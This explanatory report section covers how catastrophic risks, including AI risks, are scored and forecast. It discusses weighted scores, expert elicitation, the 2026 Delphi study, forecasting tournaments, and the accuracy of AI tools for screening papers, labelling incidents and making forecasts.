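UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) also lists the committee's finding that ministers have not communicated national risks openly or consistently enough. The 2023 edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* was more open than earlier editions because officials based it directly on the classified assessment for the first time, leaving information out only for a specific reason such as national security. But they put the most sensitive risks into groups and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. An outside reader therefore could not tell whether a group in the middle of the grid contained one very severe risk and several minor ones.

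### Weighted scores

Public health bodies sometimes score diseases on several criteria instead of only two. The World Health Organization has used this approach to choose which diseases most need research. Experts score each disease on matters such as how easily it spreads, how often it kills and whether a treatment exists. They give each criterion a weight, multiply every score by its weight and add up the results:

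S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each *x* is a score, each *w* is a weight and the weights add up to 1.

The method shows more of the reasoning than a single impact score does. A reader can see that a disease ranked high because no treatment exists, and a research funder can act on that. The method can also include factors that a matrix leaves out, such as how much a new vaccine would help.

The result depends heavily on the weights. For example, experts might score two imaginary diseases from 0 to 5 on spread, deadliness and lack of treatment. Disease A gets 5, 2 and 2, and Disease B gets 2, 5 and 4.

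| Weights for spread, deadliness and lack of treatment | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

Both sets of weights are reasonable. Someone worried about the next pandemic would care most about spread, while a doctor in a region with local outbreaks might care more about treatment.

Adding the scores also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a zero on another, which can be wrong for catastrophes. A deadly, untreatable disease that cannot pass between people would get a fairly high total despite being a poor candidate for a human pandemic. Multiplying the scores would give it zero, but then a single doubtful zero could remove a dangerous disease from the list. A better solution is to decide which conditions a disease must meet to qualify, and to use weights only for the diseases that meet them.

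### Description without a single score

The 2024 RAND assessment by Willis and colleagues for the US government examines six threats separately, from supereruptions to AI. For each, it describes how likely a catastrophe is, what harm it could do and what remains uncertain. The researchers did not combine these into one score or rank the threats.

A British-style matrix would not have helped much with catastrophes of this size. Over five years, the paper's yearly estimates come to about 0.03% for a supereruption and about 0.00005% for a three-kilometre asteroid. Both events fall below 0.2% and would be catastrophic, so they would land in the same cell even though the supereruption is hundreds of times as likely as the asteroid.

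Separate written accounts of each risk also avoid treating very different kinds of evidence as the same. Geologists can count past eruptions and astronomers can track asteroids, but nobody can count past catastrophes caused by AI. If AI were scored on the same scale as asteroids, its number would look equally reliable. In prose, the researchers can explain that one figure comes from a physical record and another mostly from judgment.

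If researchers describe risks without ranking them, somebody else has to compare them. An official who faces six threats and has money for two programmes will end up ranking the threats, probably in private and with less knowledge than the researchers had. Descriptions are a good basis for that decision if the official writes down how they made it. Otherwise, a published matrix of likelihood and impact is easier for outsiders to challenge, even though its broad cells introduce errors.

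### Thresholds that trigger action

Companies that develop advanced AI use a different kind of tier, based on what a model can do. They define dangerous abilities in advance and commit to stronger safeguards once a model has one. This approach doesn't require an estimate of how likely a disaster is, which is useful when a risk has no history. Testers instead try to determine whether the model has the ability.

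Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with weapons that already exist in some form and a higher one for help with new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), a report on that model's safety tests, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

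Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

He doubts that the warning would come early enough. Suppose testers could score a model's skill at designing weapons out of 100, with the threshold at 80. If successive models scored 60, 65, 70 and 75, the company would have time to prepare its safeguards. If the scores went from 60 straight to 90, the first warning would be a model that already had the dangerous ability. The company could still refuse to release it if the tests revealed the jump. Real tests are much less exact, and a model might fail one for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as badly chosen questions.

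This problem is less common in national risk registers, because the chance of a flood or an earthquake rarely multiplies within a few months. AI developers can leave a safety margin by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level and testing models more often during training. Some harmless models would then come under strict safeguards, which would make them harder to use for purposes such as medical research.

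## How experts estimate risks that have no track record

AI developers can set a safety threshold without knowing how likely a disaster is, but comparing the risk from AI with the risk from pandemics or asteroids requires probabilities. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI have almost no past cases to count, so their probabilities have to come from models, judgment or both.

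### Where counting stops

Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly chance is *p* and never changes, the chance of 81 such years in a row is

(1 − p)^81.

| Yearly chance | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one event in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The record makes the last rate look doubtful but doesn't rule it out, and it is little help in choosing between the first two. The assumption of a constant chance is also wrong, since the danger was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in a quiet year.

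Near misses can improve estimates of rare events. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gives the example of an asteroid of a certain size hitting Earth, with a yearly chance of 0.004. There is a 67% chance that a century of records would contain no impact, so an analyst who counted only impacts would probably set the risk too low. Including asteroids of that size that passed close by would correct the estimate. Analysts can use physics to work out how near an asteroid came to hitting Earth, but after a false alarm at a missile base, someone has to judge how close the officers came to launching.

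The fact that humanity has never gone extinct is weaker evidence of safety than the absence of a smaller disaster would be, because nobody would have survived an extinction to record it. Old records may also be a poor guide to current risks because conditions have changed. Past pandemics, for example, spread without air travel or crowded megacities.

### Building an estimate from parts

When a type of catastrophe has no track record, researchers can extrapolate from smaller events. They count minor acts of biological terrorism or ordinary solar flares, assume that the sizes follow a particular mathematical curve, and use the curve to estimate the chance of an enormous one. The estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no data to test the assumption.

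Another way is to break the event into steps that have happened before. For example, a laboratory could start a pandemic if a worker caught a modified virus and the virus then got past the safety measures. An analyst estimates the chance of the first step and the chance of the second given the first, then multiplies them. Two sets of researchers used this model for influenza experiments and, according to Beard and colleagues, reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. One of the researchers, Ron Fouchier, argued that laboratories have become safer, so estimates based on old accidents overstate the present danger. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who doubles the true figure at each of four steps gets a result 16 times too high.

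Analysts use fault trees for more complicated cases. They put the disaster at the top and work backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" or "or". Suppose a virus escapes only if two air filters fail in the same year, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of an escape is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. But if half of each filter's failures come from a power cut that stops both, the chance is about 0.5%, fifty times higher. Simple fault trees represent such shared causes poorly.

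Bayesian networks deal with them better. They replace the "and" and "or" gates with a table of probabilities for each part of the system, given the state of the parts that affect it. An analyst can update the whole network when new evidence comes in. Beard and colleagues consider these networks more rigorous than fault trees, but note that the modeller's starting probabilities can dominate the result when evidence is sparse. Evidence is usually sparse for a risk without precedent, and the starting probabilities are again a matter of opinion.

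### Asking specialists

Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, with no direct reference to a model or data. Expert elicitation, a structured way of getting judgments from specialists, is meant to make such opinions more useful.

A good interviewer can help experts estimate a risk they first dismiss as impossible. David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. After that, most gave fairly similar estimates. One still called it impossible, but could now explain that they believed public health measures would always stop the disease in time. That gives other people a reason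 they can argue with, which an estimate of zero alone would not.

Some methods give more weight to people with a record of accuracy. In Roger Cooke's method, specialists answer test questions with known answers, and the best performers' estimates count more. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project scored more than 2,000 people on their predictions of world events and found that some did well on every kind of question. These "superforecasters" beat subject specialists and professional intelligence analysts, although their accuracy fell considerably on questions more than a year ahead. Prediction markets reward accuracy with money, but they can't reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

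Combining the answers creates an easily overlooked problem. Suppose three experts each estimate the chance that somebody builds a superintelligent AI and the chance that it would then cause extinction.

| Expert | Chance that it exists | Chance of extinction if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| C | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The median of the products is 9%. Multiplying the medians of the two columns gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. Both results are arithmetically correct, but a reader who sees only the final figure will not know which method the researchers used.

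Question wording and the choice of experts also affect the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees) among the limitations of AI surveys. Beard and colleagues recommended more structured methods for AI in particular, because most existing estimates came from simple polls.

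### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied such a method to 24 categories of AI risk, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Slattery and colleagues had earlier derived the categories from 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks.

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. The organisers emailed specialists, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves. Each member needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The organisers invited 826 people through the first two routes, and 163 of them took part.

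Members rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by governments and organisations. The organisers deliberately left those efforts vague to avoid anchoring members on a figure such as a share of GDP, but they concede that members may have imagined quite different policies.

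The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 members completed all three. After the first and second rounds, members saw charts of the group's answers and each other's anonymous reasons, and could revise their own ratings.

The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
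| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

The top level of this scale originally began at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already do that much damage in a year. The organisers raised the threshold to $100 billion and chose not to add a sixth level to fill the gap, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

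Expected severity is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. For example, someone who assigns probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20% to levels 1 through 5 gets an expected severity of 3.45. The panel's five highest scores follow.

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
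| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The intervals around these estimates overlap, so their order means little. Expected severity also weights every step on the scale equally, so moving from negligible to minor adds as much as moving from severe to catastrophic. This is why false information scores so close to dangerous capabilities despite a much lower chance of catastrophe.

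Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic efforts, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading these startling numbers too literally. They call 10% a "descriptive reference level" for comparing the risks, and say that small changes in the wording of the scale could move some risks across it. They also describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies. Elsewhere, though, they note that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite American dam safety guidelines. That comparison works only if the percentages mean roughly what an engineer's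 would, a reading they warn against in the footnote.

Many of the risks overlap, so it would also be wrong to combine them as though they were independent. For example, if an AI system helped terrorists make a biological weapon, the event could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the panel never estimated that figure.

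The percentages are averages, which a few very worried people can raise a lot. If eight members say 2% and two say 80%, the average is 17.6%, although the typical answer is 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that members disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes, so this probably affected the averages. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may also worry more than other specialists, and each member rated the risks closest to their own work. The answers are still useful, but they are better evidence of what a large group of AI risk specialists fears than of how often such disasters happen.

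### The tournament that did not produce agreement

An earlier project tried to find out whether specialists and good forecasters would agree if they had enough time to argue. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made forecasts about nuclear weapons, disease and AI, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions.

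"Catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Ezra Karger of the institute explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Extinction was a separate question. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median answers.

| By 2100, from any cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
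|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times as high for extinction, which is further from anything on record. *The Extinction Tournament*, by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, reports that the two groups did not converge and that months of argument changed their estimates only slightly. The organisers had hoped for convergence because the groups combined subject knowledge with forecasting skill.

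For a follow-up, the institute chose 22 people who disagreed about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the concerned group's estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%. These are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not to move all the way to the concerned view. An argument the sceptic has already heard can hardly provide evidence that strong.

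The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys the same group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). This shows whether individuals change their minds, which a survey of different people each year cannot show. After the institute launched the panel in *Introducing LEAP*, critics noticed another wording problem. One question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the report presented the answers as the probability of that progress. The institute corrected the text.

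### How much depends on the word "catastrophe"

In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster by 2050 differed by a factor of 31 depending on how the disaster was defined. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the same panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 2%.

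This explains much of the Delphi results. Experts on the institute's panel gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of reaching the top of its scale. That scale begins at one million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the damage figure.

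A rough calculation suggests that using closer definitions removes most of the gap between the institute's figure and the Delphi figure. The institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller kind of AI disaster, if it happens by 2050, will come by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 16%, though this is only an approximation because it multiplies two medians. Changing the definition therefore raises the institute's estimate from 0.3% to about 16%.

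The 16% covers every kind of AI accident or attack, and it takes only 50 deaths to qualify, yet the Delphi panel gave a higher number for one risk out of 24. The use of averages instead of medians and the makeup of the panel probably both contribute to the remaining difference. The Delphi scale also counts harms not measured in deaths or money, such as the global collapse of democracy, and does not clearly require a single event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI is behind only some of those losses.

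Saeri and colleagues say that their definition is more lenient than the tournament's. They also find their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose test, because an estimate of 15% would pass even if the platforms' forecast was 1.5%. The platform question they cite also sets a threshold of only 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

The Delphi percentages are hard to use in a list of global catastrophic risks because they include much smaller disasters. The threshold that RAND discussed, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, is ten times the Delphi minimum for deaths and a hundred times its minimum for money. Copying 21.5% into a list built on that threshold would make AI look far more likely to cause a global catastrophe than even this worried panel said.

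### What a forecasting record can tell

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved, though their errors differed by subject. Overall accuracy so far therefore doesn't show which group to trust when they disagree.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had given this a chance of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

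Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts also overestimated the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. So experts may have been more accurate about AI simply because they expect technology to advance faster.

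Individual forecasters of either kind were no more accurate than the crude rules of predicting no change or assuming the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. That is a good reason to consult a group, even if nobody can tell in advance which members to trust.

Superforecasters did worse on AI in Benjamin Todd's more recent scoring. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94%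 by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and some were Todd's own, so this review is less systematic than the tournament's scoring. Forecasters also got some important things right, such as the absence so far of large effects on employment. Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%, though the same forecasters' prediction for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. But the tournament showed the same bias with different questions, so the overall pattern is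 hard to dismiss.

This doesn't show that superforecasters are equally wrong about catastrophe. An AI system that can design a weapon causes deaths only if someone uses the system or it acts on its own, and defences then fail. Those steps depend on people and institutions as well as on the technology. The tournament's organisers found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks.

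Expectations about progress do feed into estimates of risk, though, and the institute's survey gives an idea of how strongly. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08%. If it is rapid, the figure is 1%. Someone who accepts both numbers and gives rapid progress a 10% chance should estimate the overall risk at

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.08% = 0.17%.

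If this person had badly underestimated the chance of rapid progress and raised it to 80%, their total estimate would be nearly five times higher, but still only 0.82%. The remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether anyone could stop it.

Superforecasters have revised their views since 2025. Their average rating of AI's expected impact, on a scale that runs to 10, rose by 0.39 in nine months, while the experts' average rose by 0.20, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. They also put the chance of the smaller kind of AI disaster by 2050 at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. New results seem to have changed their views more than months of debate did in 2022.

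No similar stream of results exists for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none happens, both look good, because the chance of no disasters was 68% under the first forecast and 96% under the second. About 330 such questions would have to resolve without a disaster before the evidence would favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. Researchers can get evidence sooner by scoring forecasts of lesser events that happen more often. The tournament includes some that resolve in 2030, such as the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, for which both groups predicted about two.

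## What AI tools add to scanning and scoring

Horizon scans and expert panels, such as the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, take a lot of human time. AI tools can do parts of this work much faster, including screening research papers, labeling incidents, monitoring the news and estimating probabilities. Whether an organization can rely on the tools depends on how often they are wrong and which risks the errors affect.

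### Screening research papers

*Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes a bibliography of research on existential and global catastrophic risk that volunteers and a machine-learning model keep up to date. The researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe", and had 12,635 publications by August 2018. Anyone could sign up to read the titles and abstracts and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant, and 51 people assessed 10,001 publications.

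The researchers then trained a neural network on those judgments, using the opening words of the abstracts from 80% of the assessed publications, and tested it on the other 20%. They measured recall, which is the share of relevant papers that the network picks out, and precision, which is the share of its picks that are relevant. A lower threshold for calling a paper relevant raises recall and usually reduces precision. The table shows three settings, applied to 2,758 publications that nobody had yet read.

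| Setting | Recall | Precision | Papers left to read | Estimated relevant papers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall setting, people would read fewer than half of the papers and miss about 13 relevant ones. CSER's *Machine Learning*, an undated table on the project's website, shows a similar result, with 95% recall at 21% precision.

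These figures measure agreement with the volunteers, who often disagreed with each other. Among papers that at least one of several readers had marked as relevant, average agreement was only 56%. It was 74% for biotechnology and above average for AI and climate change, but not for ecosystem failure, war or the failure of critical systems. Shackelford and colleagues warn that the field could sideline these less distinctive risks. A network trained on the volunteers' judgments probably classifies papers on clear-cut subjects best, so the few papers it misses may come mostly from subjects that researchers already neglect.

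Recall also counts only papers that the keyword search found. The search can miss a paper about a new danger if the paper uses none of the field's usual phrases, and it misses most books because Scopus includes few of them.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a more obvious failure. The team used software that reorders the unread papers after each human decision, putting the most promising first. Reviewers stop when several conditions hold, including a run of 50 irrelevant papers. The team had chosen four key papers that any good search should find. Three appeared, but the fourth was several thousand places further down, which the researchers attribute to a bug. When they switched to another model, the missing paper was among its first two suggestions.

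The team left 9,343 of 17,288 records unread. Of the 43 documents they first included, 22 came from citation searches or experts' suggestions and 21 from the database search. The team's contacts helped make up for the limits of an automated search, although relying on people's contacts is a weakness of horizon scanning.

### Labelling risks and incidents

That search produced the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that researchers, companies and governments have named in existing frameworks. Its growth comes from its *Repository Update* (2025) and the later paper by Slattery and colleagues.

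| Version | Frameworks | Categories of risk |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | About 770 |
| December 2024 | 56 | About 1,070 |
| April 2025 | 65 | Over 1,600 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

People, not language models, coded these entries. They recorded whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. They also placed each risk in one of 24 subdomains. For example, someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain is a human, intentional, post-release risk in the disinformation subdomain. One person coded each risk and consulted the team when necessary. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels.

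The database is a good checklist, but its counts do not measure danger, because Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity. A risk with 50 entries could be smaller than a risk with two. Only 7% of the frameworks cover risks from many AI systems interacting, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. These percentages show how often authors wrote about a subject, and one influential framework can raise them several times over. The first search, for example, included several closely related taxonomies of language-model risks.

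The AI Incident Tracker, a related project, uses language models to label incidents from raw reports by the kind of risk, its cause and the severity of the harm. It grew out of a tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). The tracker covers 1,600 reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*.

MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. The experts first worked separately, then agreed on a label for each incident. On the severity of harm, the broad domain and the cause, several models agreed with those final labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. On risk levels under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

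Experts agreed only weakly with one another on severity, which matters most in a ranking. They scored 0.31 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model that matches this human standard is about as reliable as two people who often disagree.

The comparison also favours the models slightly. Suppose there are two possible labels and each expert independently chooses the right one 80% of the time. The experts will agree with each other on 68% of incidents. If discussion then always leads them to the right answer, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match their final labels on 80% of incidents. The model will appear to beat the human standard even though it is only as accurate as each expert was before the discussion.

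### Watching the news

News monitoring is used to find events rather than papers. The World Health Organization has a system that collects public reports of possible disease outbreaks, and Sentinel, a team of forecasters, searches the news for early signs of global catastrophes. In both cases, people judge what the software finds.

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors harm from AI. The system retrieves news events tagged with subjects such as self-driving cars or facial recognition. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither using a summary of it, so details missing from the summary cannot affect the result.

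Real warnings are rare, so even an accurate system of this kind can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million news events are early signs of a catastrophe, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest. It would produce 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, so someone would still have to sort through them. A stricter classifier would save time but miss more of the real signs.

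Monitors are also limited to what people report. According to TIME, journalists cover only some AI incidents, and not all of those reach the AI Incident Database, the source for MIT's tracker. Voluntary reporting also biases the sample, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. A rise in the incident count may mean more harm, more press interest or more people sending in reports.

### Language models as forecasters

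Language models can also estimate probabilities directly. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems and superforecasters on future events. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

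Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round, the best model scored 0.101, behind superforecasters at 0.081. The institute expected models to catch up in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, a system from Cassi AI and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

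Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human answers date from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the time gap grows less reliable, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

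Metaculus avoids the problem by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with AI systems every season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat the ten best systems by 0.26 points a question in summer 2026. A gap that small could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, it was about 20 points. The claim of near-equality is therefore also true when AI systems are compared with current human forecasts, although professionals still took the top four individual places.

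Much of the models' accuracy on platform questions depends on seeing the market's price, a crowd forecast that a list of catastrophes cannot provide. ForecastBench shows participants this price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the results, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. The institute had also tested its own simpler models with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 71, while superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

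The best systems therefore seem to add some information to the market price, and they can search for evidence that the simpler models lacked. But no market offers a well-tested price for a war that kills a tenth of humanity, and the result without prices suggests that a model may forecast poorly without one.

Errors about very unlikely events barely change a forecaster's score, whether the forecaster is a person or an AI model. If a disaster doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by only about 0.0001 in Brier score, roughly 1/200 of the earlier gap between the best model and superforecasters.

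Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least equal to top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but says that nobody yet knows how far this extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions. A conditional question might ask how much an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. People who rank risks often ask such questions, for instance when they estimate how much a treaty would reduce the danger of nuclear war.

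### Simulated expert panels

Another approach is to have language models play the members of an expert panel. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for the organisation SaferAI. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each with four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

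The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers with little or no help from AI, using threat data, past cases and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could complete hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one kind of attack, in two rounds separated by a discussion. Simulated experts with assigned backgrounds provided estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

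The simulated experts' probabilities closely followed the human ones. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they often predicted a much smaller effect from AI than the humans did, so their estimates of total risk were lower. The difference grew as the hacking tasks became harder. Since errors multiply in a model like this, a panel that set each of the three quantities 30% too low would estimate the expected damage at about a third of the correct figure.

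The humans were not necessarily right, since their estimates of the quantities themselves varied widely. The simulated experts' lower uncertainty is more worrying, especially because the difference was largest for very capable AI, where there is the least experience to draw on. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests simulated panels whose members share reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. It examines whether the panels' estimates respond sensibly to evidence, predict quantities that researchers can check, and agree with human experts. The paper calls the findings encouraging. Researchers can also rerun a simulated panel without one piece of evidence to see how much the estimate depended on it, which is impossible with human experts because they cannot forget what they have read.

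The researchers chose cybersecurity because they could split attacks into steps and check some predictions against known results. Good performance in cybersecurity is weak evidence that a simulated panel can estimate the chance of human extinction, which nobody can check.

### Errors that can change a ranking

A language model may give different answers to the same question. In MIT's pilot, each model classified the same incidents three times. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at an average of 94%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. If those rates held for all 1,600 incidents, running the tracker again without any new information could change about 100 labels in a typical category with Opus and 500 with Haiku. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

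The MIT team also warns that models tend to use only a narrow part of a rating scale. If a model gives nearly every risk a 3 out of 5, tiny differences will determine the ranking.

The wording of instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. For the EU risk levels, the MIT team had Opus examine the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, and the incidents and experts' answers unchanged, Opus matched or beat the human standard on every set of labels.

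An unclear category can also put a subject too high on a list. MIT researchers and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested five models against six human reviewers on six AI governance documents before mapping over 950. The total has since passed 1,000, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). "Governance failure" ranked among the most covered risks, but the researchers tell readers of MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* to disregard that result because the model had not interpreted the category well enough.

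The order of the options is another possible source of error. Language models can favour an option because of its place in a list, although they do not tire as the conservation scan's participants did.

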